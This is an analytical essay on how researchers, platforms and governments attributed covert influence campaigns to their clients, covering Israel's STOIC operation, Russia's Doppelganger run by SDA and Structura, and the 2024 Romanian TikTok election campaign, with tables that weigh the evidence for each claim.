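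The $2 million figure has become firmer as other outlets have repeated it. The Times saw one message that set a budget of about $2 million. CyberScoop gave the figure as "at least" $2 million, and Michigan Public (2024) said STOIC was being paid $2 million. The Times did not report seeing an invoice or bank transfer that would show the money was paid.

Haaretz's *Israel Secretly Targeted American Lawmakers With Gaza War Influence Campaign* (2024) also says the ministry commissioned the operation, citing unnamed sources and information it had obtained. According to Haaretz, the ministry wanted somebody else to carry it out because exposure could cause a crisis for Israel. Voices of Israel, a company that received half its original funding from the government, was one candidate for the job, but it denied any connection with the campaign. A ministry source told the paper that, in general, the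 ministry funds unofficial campaigns as well as official ones.

The two accounts differ on how the ministry was connected to the firm, which matters for the denial. The Times reports that the ministry hired STOIC. Haaretz reports that the ministry commissioned the work and an Israeli company ran it, and also mentions an unnamed organisation that acquired a system for online influence campaigns. If another body acted between the ministry and STOIC, the ministry could have commissioned the campaign without signing a contract with the firm. Neither newspaper has shown that this happened.

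The ministry told the Times that it had no involvement in the campaign and no connection to STOIC. It called the Times's claims "baseless", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Diaspora Affairs Ministry behind influence op. to target US lawmakers*, and JNS reported that Israel had called them "false". The minister, Amichai Chikli, called the story "absolute lies". The Algemeiner's *'Absolute Lies': Israeli Minister Denounces New York Times Article* objected to the word "secretive" because the ministry had published an open request for proposals for digital initiatives. That request shows that the ministry was open about its general interest in online campaigns, but not whether it ordered accounts posing as Americans.

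STOIC has neither confirmed nor denied the reports. It did not answer the Times, declined repeated requests from Haaretz, and told Calcalist "no comment" through its media adviser. Within days of Meta and OpenAI naming it, STOIC had taken down LinkedIn posts that promoted its AI campaigns.

The newspapers' account is more credible than the denial. The Times had four sources from inside the ministry, plus messages and recordings. Haaretz had its own sources, though some may be the same people. The ministry has not offered another explanation of who paid. Still, nobody outside the two newsrooms can examine the documents or judge how much the sources knew.

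Attempts to get official records have not settled the matter. According to The Seventh Eye, an Israeli media watchdog, the Movement for Freedom of Information asked the ministry in November 2024 which influence experts Chikli had been messaging and what budgetary dealings the ministry had with them. The ministry refused the request about the messages on the ground that they were on the minister's personal phone, and ignored the one about budgets. The movement then petitioned the Jerusalem district court. In its petition, it says that the ministry acted through a commercial company, but it cites press investigations for this and adds no new evidence. An answer about budgets could have provided some.

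In November 2024 DFRLab described another network of accounts posing as Americans and Canadians to promote pro-Israel messages on X, and said it did not know whether the network was linked to the earlier one. A month later, DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) described accounts with what looked like AI-generated faces pushing hashtags against Qatar. STOIC had also targeted Qatar, but given Twitter's experience with Venezuela, a shared topic and style should not be enough to count these accounts as STOIC's.

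### Why the companies could name the firm and not the customer

The claims about STOIC rest on quite different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts formed one network | Platform and AI company records; identical posts and pictures that anyone could see | Nobody publicly |
| STOIC ran the network | Undisclosed company records; the code FakeReporter found | Nobody publicly; STOIC won't comment |
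| The ministry commissioned the American campaign | Unnamed officials and unpublished documents | The ministry and its minister |
| The campaign cost about $2 million | One message setting a budget | The ministry, which denies any role |
| The Histadrut ordered the posts praising it | The content of the posts | The Histadrut |

Platforms have records of the people who log in, and in a contractor's campaign those people work for the contractor. The client can give its instructions in a meeting and pay by bank transfer, and the firm can buy advertising with its own card. David Agranovich, who was responsible for disrupting such threats at Meta, told CyberScoop that commercial services like these work by "hiding the client who's behind them". Better detection of fake accounts would only yield more evidence about the firm.

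Meta's other cases support this explanation. In the same report, Franklin and colleagues linked a Croatian network to people associated with the youth wing of the HDZ, the party leading the government, and a Bangladeshi network to people associated with a non-profit and with the Awami League, then the ruling party. Meta was evidently willing to name political organisations, including governing parties. The difference was probably that these operators had their own ties to the party, so evidence about who ran the accounts was also evidence about whom they served.

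OpenAI could read the operators' prompts, which might have mentioned a client, but its published account cites no such prompt. The topics are poor evidence of who was paying. OpenAI noticed that the same accounts switched from posting about Canada to posting about the United States, India or the Histadrut, so they evidently belonged to the firm, which used them for whatever it was working on. Several customers may have been paying, or STOIC may have made some of the material to show buyers. The Times attributed only the American campaign to the ministry, which had no obvious reason to praise trade union leaders or support India's opposition.

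The Histadrut told Calcalist that it had never hired the firm. The staff's political histories don't identify the client either, since STOIC's founder had advised the Labor Party and its chief technology officer, according to the firm's website, had worked on campaigns for Likud, Labor's traditional rival. Calcalist also reported that the Indian content favoured the ruling party when it actually opposed that party, so the article would mislead anyone using it to guess at an Indian client.

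Meta's report does connect one campaign, the Russian operation known as Doppelganger, to a government that directed it, but it quotes the US Treasury for that claim.

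## Doppelganger: two Moscow companies and their government client

Doppelganger was a Russian operation that published fake articles on copies of Western news websites. Some of the documents linking it to the Russian government are public, whereas those linking STOIC to an Israeli ministry are held by two newspapers. Meta named two Moscow companies as Doppelganger's operators in December 2022. In September 2024 the US Justice Department released extracts from notes that the head of one company had taken at meetings with Kremlin officials, and journalists obtained thousands of that company's files the same autumn. Readers can now compare the early attributions with what the contractor wrote in private.

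### How the operation worked

EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that investigates disinformation aimed at the EU, named the operation. In *Doppelganger*, Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) found clones of at least 17 news outlets, including Bild, The Guardian and the Italian agency ANSA. The operators copied the sites' designs and bought web addresses that resembled the real ones, such as Der Spiegel's with .ltd instead of .de.

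Only the full link to a particular article opened a fake page. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Pro-Kremlin Network Impersonates Legitimate Websites and Floods Social Media with Lies*, the clones' homepages redirected visitors to the real newspaper, so anyone who checked a clone by typing in its short address would have found nothing wrong. Because search engines generally did not list the clones, the operators had to bring readers in through social media.

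The operators used advertisements and fake accounts. Meta removed 1,633 Facebook accounts, 703 pages and 29 Instagram accounts, as Nimmo and Torrey (2022) report in *Taking down coordinated inauthentic behavior from Russia and China*. The operators had spent about $105,000 on advertising. Their main target was Germany, followed by France, Italy, Ukraine and Britain. Their articles criticised Ukrainian refugees and argued that sanctions on Russia would backfire.

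The results on Facebook were poor. About 4,000 accounts followed the pages, and Meta's automated systems had caught most of the network before the company started to investigate. When the operators launched a German petition against "unacceptable generosity" to refugees, nearly all the Facebook posts linking to it came from their own accounts.

They also ran a news site under its own name, Reliable Recent News (RRN), in seven languages. Russian diplomatic missions in five countries, including Sweden and Malaysia, shared links to it on their Facebook pages. The posts showed that Russian diplomats liked the content, but diplomats could have shared a site set up without government orders.

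### From a Russian network to two named companies

German journalists reported on part of the campaign first, and Meta began its investigation after reading their work. EU DisinfoLab and Meta published their findings on the same day, 27 September 2022. Both placed the operation in Russia, and neither named a company. Meta released a list of web addresses, petitions and Telegram channels. EU DisinfoLab's technical partner, the Swedish digital forensics group Qurium, described the servers behind the cloned sites and listed more than 50 addresses in *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*. Outsiders could use these indicators to check that the sites were connected, but not to find out who was paying for them.

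On 15 December Meta added one sentence to its September announcement, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022). The sentence said that Meta's investigations had "linked" the network to two firms in Russia, the information technology company Structura National Technologies and the marketing and political consulting firm Social Design Agency (SDA). It gave no evidence and did not mention a client. Meta's *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022), published the same day, makes the stronger claim that the company was able to "attribute" the network to the two firms.

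In July 2023, VIGINUM, the French government agency that looks for foreign interference online, published evidence linking RRN to War on Fakes, a supposed fact-checking site that went online hours after Russia invaded Ukraine. RRN's first articles were exact copies of War on Fakes articles. The login page for War on Fakes administrators also redirected to another address, which VIGINUM treated as a technical link to RRN. War on Fakes' registration had been updated by a Russian citizen known to have worked at ANO Dialog, an organisation set up in 2019 under the supervision of Moscow's city government and Vladimir Putin's Presidential Administration.

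This was the first public evidence connecting the fake news sites to a state body, and outsiders could verify much of it. But the connection was indirect. A former employee may work for anyone, and VIGINUM's evidence linked ANO Dialog to RRN and War on Fakes, whereas the two companies Meta had named were thought to be running the clones.

The EU imposed sanctions the same month on seven people and five organisations, including SDA, Structura and ANO Dialog. According to its published reasons, "government bodies or bodies affiliated to the Russian State" took part, which leaves open whether the government itself did. The US Treasury was firmer in March 2024, when it sanctioned the two companies and their heads, Ilya Gambashidze of SDA and Nikolai Tupikin of Structura. It said they had acted at the direction of the Presidential Administration. The accompanying explanation describes the fake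 websites in detail but gives no details about who gave the directions.

Both companies advertised their work for Russian government bodies, including the lower house of parliament and the interior ministry. As with Smaat's customer list, this did not show who had ordered the fake articles.

### What the affidavit added

The missing evidence came in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting the seizure of 32 web addresses. The affidavit presents only the government's case. The agent had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, and the companies could not respond before the judge decided. The only reply it records from Gambashidze is secondhand. A relative in the United States told the FBI that Gambashidze had said "what they say about me is not completely true".

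The FBI agent's most important evidence is Gambashidze's own notes on at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. In the earliest notes the agent describes, dated 16 April 2022, someone called "SVK" leads a discussion of how to strengthen support for the invasion. SVK says that to be effective they need to create a "nuclear psychosis", and Gambashidze records SVK's reaction to each idea, for example "the right thing to do". The agent identifies SVK as Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, Putin's first deputy chief of staff. The identification is safe because the initials match, other notes call the man Sergey, and the others were seeking his approval, but it is still the FBI's reading of an abbreviation.

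In July 2022 the group agreed to concentrate on Germany because "the Germans are more dependent than the French". At another meeting that month, a participant whom the agent identifies as Sofia Zakharova, a Kremlin official, told the others to create websites for a German audience. A note from January 2023 reads "They are expecting fake news from us every day", and according to another from that month, the participants had "reported to the President about the project". The agent takes "the President" to mean Putin. Even if he is right, the note shows only that somebody at a meeting said Putin had been told.

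These notes record officials choosing a target country and giving tasks to named people. They therefore come closer than anything in the Smaat or STOIC cases to showing that a state ordered an operation, which Healey's scale of state responsibility distinguishes from coordinating one.

Other evidence ties SDA to particular fake articles. The company had at least 27 invoices for translation, and the file names on them match headlines on the cloned sites. An invoice of 18 December 2023 lists "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles", and a fake Washington Post page carried an article with almost the same title. The FBI also found that somebody used the same device for an SDA employee's email account and for the account of Journalisten Freikorps, another of the operation's invented news outlets. The invoices do not show who was paying SDA.

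Investigating who leased the web addresses was less productive. Four customers with invented identities had leased many of the clones' addresses, and they logged in mostly during Moscow business hours. The FBI traced the cryptocurrency that paid for many of the leases to a Russian man's account at an exchange. He told investigators that he only moved money for other people and did not know where it came from. The agent also argues that connecting through several rented servers in a row, as the operators did, is commonly associated with "state-sanctioned action". That argument is weak because elsewhere in the affidavit he describes criminals using the same kinds of service.

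The evidence contains at least one inconsistency. According to the affidavit, somebody registered RRN's address on 6 June 2022 using a Gmail account, but Google's records show that the account was created in July 2023. The owner may have updated the contact details later, or one of the dates may be wrong. The link to a person doesn't depend on these dates, because the phone number on the account matched one that a Russian woman had given on US visa applications.

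### The leaked files and the earlier claims

Journalists and researchers received a much larger set of SDA's internal files in the autumn of 2024, covering its methods, funding and internal communication. CREST's *The Deceptors* puts the number at over 2,700, while *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) draws on more than 3,000.

The FBI had obtained its SDA documents before June 2024, and they may overlap with the leaked ones. Where the same file appears in both collections, the leak does not independently confirm it. But Meta made its attribution nearly two years earlier, when neither collection was public, and could draw on its own records of accounts and payments. The agreement between Meta's finding and SDA's documents is therefore the best reason to believe both.

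| Earlier claim | Who made it | What the 2024 documents did |
|---|---|---|
| The operators were in Russia | Alaphilippe and colleagues; Nimmo and Torrey, September 2022 | Confirmed it |
| SDA and Structura ran the network | Meta, December 2022 | Confirmed it, with much more evidence about SDA than about Structura |
| RRN was part of the same operation | Nimmo and Torrey, September 2022 | Confirmed it, and assigned RRN to ANO Dialog and the clones to SDA and Structura |
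| The operation started in May 2022 | Nimmo and Torrey, September 2022 | Refined it: planning meetings had begun by mid-April |
| State bodies or their affiliates took part | The EU, July 2023 | Refined it: named officials gave instructions and judged the work |
| The Presidential Administration directed the work | US Treasury, March 2024 | Supplied the first public evidence |

Gambashidze's notes on RRN support the division of labour. In one, he wrote that "Russian" in the name "Russian Reliable News" had become "Recent", which kept the initials, and that it "was sent by Tabak", the surname of ANO Dialog's head. The agent adds that the same articles appeared on the clones and on ANO Dialog's sites, so the two halves of the operation evidently shared material.

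The documents also revealed plans that nobody had publicly attributed to these companies. One proposal, the "Good Old U.S.A. Project", aimed to persuade American voters in the 2024 election that their government should spend its money at home instead of in Ukraine. Others targeted Mexico and Israel, partly to influence related communities in the United States. The proposals alone don't show that anybody approved or carried out these plans. For the American plan, there is some evidence from outside SDA. Records that Meta handed over under a warrant show that Doppelganger bought advertisements about US politicians through pages with names like "CNN California".

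In its *Doppelganger hub*, an archive of reports on the operation, EU DisinfoLab still writes that the two companies "allegedly" led it. The word is accurate because no court has tried the case, but the evidence against the companies is now far stronger than against any other contractor described so far.

### What SDA told its client about its success

One of the published SDA files is a list of 15 publications about Russian influence operations, from sources including Meta, Wired, Le Monde and the French foreign ministry. Its title refers to "countermeasures" by foreign agencies, but it opens with the claim that Western countries are "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". The FBI agent treated the list as an admission that SDA was behind Doppelganger. It also resembles the press cuttings that a public relations firm gives a client.

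The cuttings don't show that readers believed SDA's articles, as SDA wanted them to. The most impressive line in the folder is Meta's description of the "largest and most aggressive covert influence operation from Russia since 2017", but Meta was describing the operators' size and persistence, not their effect on readers. Some cuttings may not concern SDA's work. In one, Microsoft describes celebrities being tricked into recording videos against Ukraine's president, but it blames only "Russia-aligned influence actors".

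Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studies disinformation, examined the leaked files for the Foreign Affairs article "The Lies Russia Tells Itself". He argues that the contractor exaggerated its results to its client and counted exposure in the West as proof of success. Rid told Lawfare's podcast that believing in a huge threat helps create a real one. Contractors get work because people are afraid of influence operations, and that fear grows when researchers describe the contractors' work as formidable.

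Pamment and Tsurtsumia similarly found that Western countermeasures had not had their intended effect and that SDA had used them to strengthen its position. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which published their report, says in its summary that the campaign's impact "has been overestimated". Lund University, where both researchers work, says more cautiously that they found overestimates in "some Western analyses".

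Most of SDA's measures of success counted work done. A plan for posting comments set a target of 1,000 a day per country, or 60,000 a month for France and Germany together. A contractor can meet that target even if nobody reads the comments. Other measures tracked outcomes that SDA didn't control. According to Jukes's *'Engineering Human Souls'*, which draws on reporting by the investigative network OCCRP, one file defined success in Germany as the far-right AfD party reaching 20% in the polls. Party support changes for many reasons, so SDA could have taken credit for a rise it didn't contribute to.

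Some of the promises look careless as well. A manual for a campaign in Ukraine proposes a website that would publish about 50 items a day and promises more than 20,000 after a year. At 50 a day, it would have 18,250. The same plan forecasts over 100 million views.

The origin of such figures is easily lost when others repeat them. Finabel (2025) writes that SDA distributed 33.9 million comments between January and April 2024, citing Pamment and Tsurtsumia. Since those researchers worked from SDA's files, the number probably comes from SDA's own reporting. It is about 8.5 million comments a month, 140 times the quota for France and Germany. This isn't impossible, because the quota covered only two countries and the German foreign ministry counted over a million German-language tweets from suspected fake accounts in four weeks, according to Der Spiegel. But Finabel states the figure as fact,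 without mentioning that it may be SDA's own count.

Some evidence suggests that countermeasures also hindered SDA. In its plan for comments, SDA advised against posting links to RRN or the clones, because social networks treated these links as spam and deleted the comments. If that was true, ordinary spam filters had blocked one of the operation's main ways of reaching readers. But SDA was proposing a new commenting service in the same document, so it had a reason to say the old method no longer worked.

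Gambashidze's notes suggest the client also had doubts. In July 2022 Kiriyenko said "it's an impossible task". The participants had talked somebody, probably Kiriyenko, into working on five countries, but "now he says no".

How far to trust a contractor's file therefore depends on what it was for. Gambashidze had little reason to mislead himself in private notes, and an invoice listing the wrong articles would have caused trouble with the translator, so files like these are good evidence of who did what. A proposal shows what the firm wanted to sell. Results reports are close to advertising, and so are the results that operators describe to an AI model when asking it to write up a campaign.

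Exaggeration can also mislead people about who is responsible. If SDA were to claim credit for a Paris protest in a report to the Kremlin, an investigator who found the report might blame SDA for something other people had organised. The company's list of more than 2,800 "influencers" in 81 countries could mislead investigators in a similar way. SDA was monitoring these people, and the list is not evidence that any of them worked for it or knew it existed.

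### The operators' accounts at OpenAI

The FBI also obtained records from OpenAI. According to the affidavit, five email accounts connected with Doppelganger were registered for OpenAI's services, and the operators used those services to write and edit articles and comments for RRN and related sites.

OpenAI's records could show what a user had asked the models to write and which email address they had signed up with. The FBI needed other companies' records to connect these addresses to the rest of the operation. Those records showed that one sign-up address shared a device with an RRN email account. Google's records linked another sign-up address to 37 further accounts, almost all named after the operation's invented outlets, such as "Lies of Wall Street" and "Spicy Conspiracy". The owner of that address had chosen Russian as the account's language and given a Russian phone number.

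Most of this activity was on ANO Dialog's side of the operation. SDA still had invoices from human translators in December 2023, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so AI had evidently not replaced them. None of the OpenAI evidence in the affidavit links the operation to Kiriyenko or the Presidential Administration. The FBI relied on Gambashidze's notes for that link.

### The operation since its exposure

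The operators could replace a lost website cheaply. One week after VIGINUM's report, someone using the name "RoyGeneral" leased a new address for RRN for $42.90. ANO Dialog apparently lost control of the original address in July 2024. Unknown people renamed the site "Rotten Reliable News" and used it to publish information about Doppelganger, much of which the FBI agent knew to be accurate.

Sanctions did not end the campaign either. In July 2024, CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024), based on Qurium's analysis, found that the campaign was partly relying on German and other European companies to reach readers. The German research centre CeMAS (2024) found the campaign's posts still available on X that November, with one group of accounts publishing them and another amplifying them. In January 2025, the Finnish investigation *Influence by Design* (CheckFirst, 2025) described how SDA had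 used Meta's advertising system since 2022. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) still included updates on Doppelganger.

Researchers have also begun to attribute other campaigns to SDA. The security company Recorded Future (2024) judged that SDA was "almost certainly" behind Operation Undercut, which began spreading videos with AI-generated voiceovers in December 2023. "SDA" and "Doppelganger" are therefore not interchangeable, although DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) uses both names for the same campaigns.

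Another leak of SDA files became public in 2026. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a plan called Project 2026 for a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks, meant to shape how people understand political issues and how AI chatbots present them. An AI company could not detect such an effort from its customers' accounts, because the operators would only have to publish pages and wait for chatbots to use them.

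*Projects 2026* is a translation of a leaked SDA file, published in the newsletter of Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Kremlin. It says that the Estonian outlet Delfi obtained the leak and warns that the figures are SDA's own and have not been independently verified. The file describes SDA's plans, so it cannot show how much of the network exists.

The newer files also contain more serious claims. Jukes reports that they describe "cognitive strikes", a term covering vandalism and staged provocations, and gives the example of the pig heads marked "Macron" that somebody left outside mosques in Paris. gnidaproject argues in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* that the files link the Presidential Administration to Storm-1516, a separately tracked Russian operation, and may point to some coordination with military intelligence. The pig heads were real, but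 SDA had listed other people's press coverage among its own successes, so it might also have claimed vandalism that others organised. To show that SDA organised it, investigators would need evidence like the translation invoices, such as a record of payment to the people who carried it out.

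## Romania, 2024: a paid TikTok campaign and the question of Russian involvement

Romania's interior ministry likened a paid TikTok campaign to a Russian operation. About two weeks later, journalists reported that one of the country's largest political parties had paid for it. Payment records pointed to a client the authorities had not suggested, unlike in the Doppelganger case, where the contractor's own files supported what investigators had already said about its client.

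The campaign took place before the presidential election of November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. Polls at the start of the month had put him below 1%, according to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). He had declared a campaign budget of zero. Four days after the vote, the defence council accused TikTok of giving an unnamed candidate "preferential treatment". TikTok told AFP it was "categorically false" that it had treated Georgescu's account differently, according to Fortune (2024).

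On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis released the notes that the intelligence services and the interior ministry had written for the council. The Constitutional Court annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the run-off. Romanians voted again in May 2025 and elected Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest.

### The campaign about "balance and uprightness"

In November 2024 about 130 Romanian TikTok accounts posted videos on the qualities of a good president. The influencers, many of whom usually posted about subjects such as fashion or beauty, followed a common script, used the hashtag #echilibrusiverticalitate ("balance and uprightness") and named no candidate. Many comments then named Georgescu as the person described. In its *Information Note*, the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs wrote that some of these commenters appeared to be using fake accounts, and that most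 of the influencers had not known whom they were promoting.

The influencers found the work on FameUp, a Romanian platform where advertisers post instructions, called briefs, and creators accept jobs for a fee. The fee was about 390 lei (€78) per 20,000 followers.

The ministry called the campaign "identical" to "Brother next to Brother", which it said Russia had run in Ukraine before the invasion. It wrote that in both cases the organisers gave small influencers a text to follow, presented the aim as harmless, explained how to get round TikTok's rules and later deleted the traces. The Ukrainian influencers had earned $17 a post.

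Much of this is ordinary influencer marketing. Brands also supply scripts and hashtags and pay more for bigger audiences, so the similarity is weak evidence, as it was with Twitter's Venezuelan accounts. The advice on getting round TikTok's rules is more suspicious, but the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI) found it in Telegram groups for Georgescu's supporters, while the influencers were working from a brief on FameUp. The ministry seems to have treated these two groups as one campaign.

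The timing is also a problem. The ministry wrote that it had identified no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November, and that views surged into the hundreds of millions only after the 25th, when Georgescu had already won the first round.

### Who paid, and what the payer says it bought

Around 20 December, the investigative outlet Snoop reported that Romania's tax authority, ANAF, had identified the centre-right National Liberal Party (PNL) as the campaign's client. The party had hired an agency, Kensington Communication, whose campaign reached the influencers through FameUp. *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (Kroet, 2024) quotes Snoop's source, who was shocked that taxpayers' money given to the PNL had promoted another candidate. Truthdig's *Romanian Election Undone by TikTok* puts the sum at 500,000 lei, or roughly $100,000.

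The fee provides a rough check on that sum. The ministry estimated the influencers' combined audience at 8 million followers, so at 390 lei per 20,000 followers, one post from each influencer would have cost about 156,000 lei. The reported total would have paid for about three rounds of posts, which is plausible because influencers could take up the offer once every three days. But Kensington also wrote briefs for the PNL about drugs and school safety, and some of the money may have paid for those.

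Snoop's source was anonymous, but the party and the agency have since confirmed the main point. PNL officials told reporters that they had hired the firm for an election awareness campaign, had lost interest as their candidate fell in the polls, and had learned only after the vote that others had "hijacked" the campaign. They say they then asked TikTok to take the posts down. If so, some of the deletions that the ministry compared to Russian practice may have resulted from the PNL's request.

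Kensington Communication (2024) told journalists that it had only written briefs, on the PNL's instructions, to promote pro-European and anti-extremist attitudes. It said that somebody had changed its hashtag on FameUp from "balance and seriousness" to "balance and uprightness" without its involvement, and that it did not know of any request from the party for the change. In a later statement, covered in SpotMedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, the agency denied choosing or dealing with the influencers and announced a criminal complaint over the "diversion, attack with bots, and/or cloning" of its campaign.

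FameUp named different customers, two organisations called Progresia and Fundament, according to *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that had also investigated Doppelganger. VIGINUM could find no trace of either organisation online. The interior ministry had described the company that placed the order as possibly fake, and could not find it afterwards.

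Kensington's complaint combines several claims that would need different evidence. Georgescu's supporters could have flooded the comments without access to the campaign. Changing the hashtag required access to FameUp or help from someone who had it. Cloning would mean that another customer, perhaps Progresia or Fundament, paid for a copy. Snoop compared the videos with the brief Kensington had sent it and found that the influencers had followed the PNL's guidelines. This makes a wholly separate campaign less likely but doesn't explain the hashtag. Expert Forum, a Romanian think tank, found that the script described Georgescu in terms he used about himself. FameUp's editing history and its record of which customer paid for each post could probably settle the matter.

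Some Romanians suspect the PNL of deliberately helping Georgescu because it thought he would be easy to beat in the run-off. Răzvan Lutac, one of Snoop's reporters, told Drop Site News that people had seen FameUp's director visit party headquarters repeatedly, and that he found the party's ignorance hard to understand. But one would expect a supplier to make such visits, and the plan would have worked only if the PNL's candidate had reached the run-off, which he did not. Payment records can't show whether the PNL was careless or acted deliberately, because the invoice would be the same whether it meant to help Georgescu or bought an awareness campaign that was badly run.

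### Why influencer platforms hide the client

An influencer platform adds another layer between the client and the public. Influencers see a brief and a fee, the platform gets whatever name the advertiser gives, and an agency may never meet the people who post. In the Fazze case, influencers could report that an agency had written to them on behalf of an anonymous client. FameUp's influencers had less to report, because they had no reason to think the job was political persuasion for anyone in particular.

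Tax inspectors can sometimes get past this because parties and agencies have to account for their spending, and the tax authority can compare what they report. TikTok would have found it much harder, because it did not handle FameUp's payments and the accounts belonged to real people posting under their own names.

Another agency, the South African company FA Agency, emailed influencers directly and offered them €1,000 for a video, according to the SRI. Le Monde found that it was a front company run by the Polish branch of Gambling Media Group, which markets online casinos. VIGINUM linked FA Agency to that group and to Zlodei, a Ukrainian advertising agency. FA Agency's website shared an internet address, and an unusual way of hiding email addresses in the code, with the site of another supposed agency, whose description of itself was almost the same as Gambling Media Group's. Job advertisements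 connected the group to Zlodei. This evidence is stronger than a single shared address, but it identifies only intermediaries, and the PNL's payments to Kensington do not show who these intermediaries' client was.

### The accounts, the donations and the cyberattacks

Truthdig credited the PNL's campaign with launching Georgescu's profile and called the official case a "forensic farce". bne IntelliNews' headline, *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*, goes further, although the article describes a campaign meant to help pro-Western candidates. Both claims overstate the finding. The paid videos drew 2.4 million views, while #calingeorgescu alone drew 73.2 million in seven days, according to figures VIGINUM cites from the European Digital Media Observatory. The videos may have mattered more than their views suggest, because comments naming Georgescu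 could push him up TikTok's recommendations, but most of his exposure came from elsewhere.

Some of the promotion of Georgescu came from volunteers. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) treats coordination through Telegram as central to his reach, and notes that such coordination is not inherently illegal. One channel told subscribers which videos to post, which emojis to use and how to alter a clip so that TikTok would treat it as original. TikTok told the authorities that 1,183 accounts had used the tag #CG11 in all their videos. Of these, 76 existed only to promote Georgescu, and most of the rest belonged to real people who posted willingly.

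The SRI also described a network of 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. It found that the accounts did not share internet addresses and took this as a sign that an operator was hiding the network. That may be true, but 25,000 unconnected people would also have separate addresses, so this finding is not evidence that the accounts were linked. The SRI's note contains no other technical evidence that a single operator ran them.

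Between December 2024 and January 2025, after the first round, TikTok removed a network of similar size, with 27,199 fake accounts. The similar size is not enough to treat the two networks as the same, because these accounts mainly promoted the far-right party AUR, and Georgescu only "to a lesser extent". VIGINUM's summary of TikTok's findings does not name an operator or a client. TikTok did attribute another network, aimed at Romania and Moldova, to people affiliated with the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Luca (2025), in *TikTok*, cites a HotNews investigation which found that accounts from the election campaign later spread pro-Putin propaganda. Their owners may have been working for Russia all along, or may have sold the accounts.

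The best evidence about money concerns Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian who used the TikTok name "bogpr". TikTok confirmed his identity and told the authorities that he had paid $381,000 to accounts promoting Georgescu between 24 October and 24 November. He could be linked to the accounts he paid because viewers can send money to creators through TikTok itself, whereas the platform could not see both sides of the FameUp payments. The SRI put his total donations at over €1 million and said his lifestyle did not match his company's business. These figures contradict Georgescu's declared budget of zero if the payments count as campaign spending, but they don't show where Peșchir got the money. According to *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu’s TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025), by May 2025 Georgescu's main supporter had been formally accused of buying votes, but nobody had proved the Russian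 influence that the SRI alluded to.

Romanian agencies disagree about the cyberattacks. The domestic intelligence service (SRI) reported that somebody had published login details for election websites and that Russia's actions had compromised the vote's digital security. SpotMedia's *Conflict between SRI and STS regarding the cybersecurity of elections* reports that the state telecommunications service (STS), which helped protect the systems, acknowledged attacks but did not mention anyone getting into the electoral authority's network. Neither account is evidence of who paid the influencers.

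### What prosecutors later said about Russian companies

In September 2025 prosecutor general Alex Florența said that Russia had waged a hybrid war on the election. He said investigators had identified four companies with "clear links" to Russia, some of them established in Russia, that had targeted Romanians during the campaign (Romania Insider, *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says*, 2025). He also described AI-generated messages meant to create tension. The targeting relied on stories about national nostalgia, conspiracies, religion and alternative medicine that had been in use since 2022. According to the same report, Florența said the campaign had "coincided" with Georgescu's surge online, which is a weaker claim than saying it caused the surge.

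The four may be advertising companies. *Investigation shows Russian money channeled to Romanian media and conspiracy theorists* (Ernst, 2024) reports that AdNow, the parent company of Fazze, paid at least €2 million to Romanian media and influencers between 2016 and 2024, which Snoop found in tax authority documents. Snoop and the tax authority had therefore turned up evidence pointing both towards and away from Russia. InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry publication, names AdNow, Adskeeper, Geozo and MGID as firms whose advertising space carried false headlines leading to cloned websites. These may be the prosecutors' four, but Romania Insider's report of Florența's statement doesn't name the four.

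As mayor, Dan had said in January 2025 that the public still lacked clarity about the annulment. As president, he said the authorities had solid proof of Russian involvement. According to Dumitrescu, in *Romania has solid proof of Russian involvement in presidential campaign, president says*, Dan also estimated that Georgescu had benefited from €20 million in dark money, about twenty times what the SRI had attributed to Peșchir.

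The claims now have very different support.

| Claim | What it rests on | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The PNL commissioned a campaign that ran through FameUp | Statements by the party and the agency; tax findings reported by Snoop | Whether anyone in the party wanted it to help Georgescu |
| Somebody altered or copied that campaign | Kensington's account | Who changed the hashtag, and who Progresia and Fundament are |
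| Peșchir paid accounts that promoted Georgescu | TikTok's confirmation to the authorities | Where the money came from |
| Volunteers coordinated through Telegram | Telegram posts; TikTok's data | How many votes it won |
| A single hidden operator ran 25,000 accounts | SRI assessment | Whether such an operator existed |
| Russia compromised the election's digital security | SRI assessment | The telecommunications service's report mentions no break-in |
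| Companies linked to Russia targeted Romanian voters | Prosecutors' findings; tax documents on AdNow | Whether they worked for Georgescu's campaign |
| Russia directed the promotion of Georgescu | Intelligence assessments and resemblance | Any order or payment |

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission was investigating whether TikTok had done enough to limit risks to the election, so even a finding against the company would not identify who was behind the accounts.

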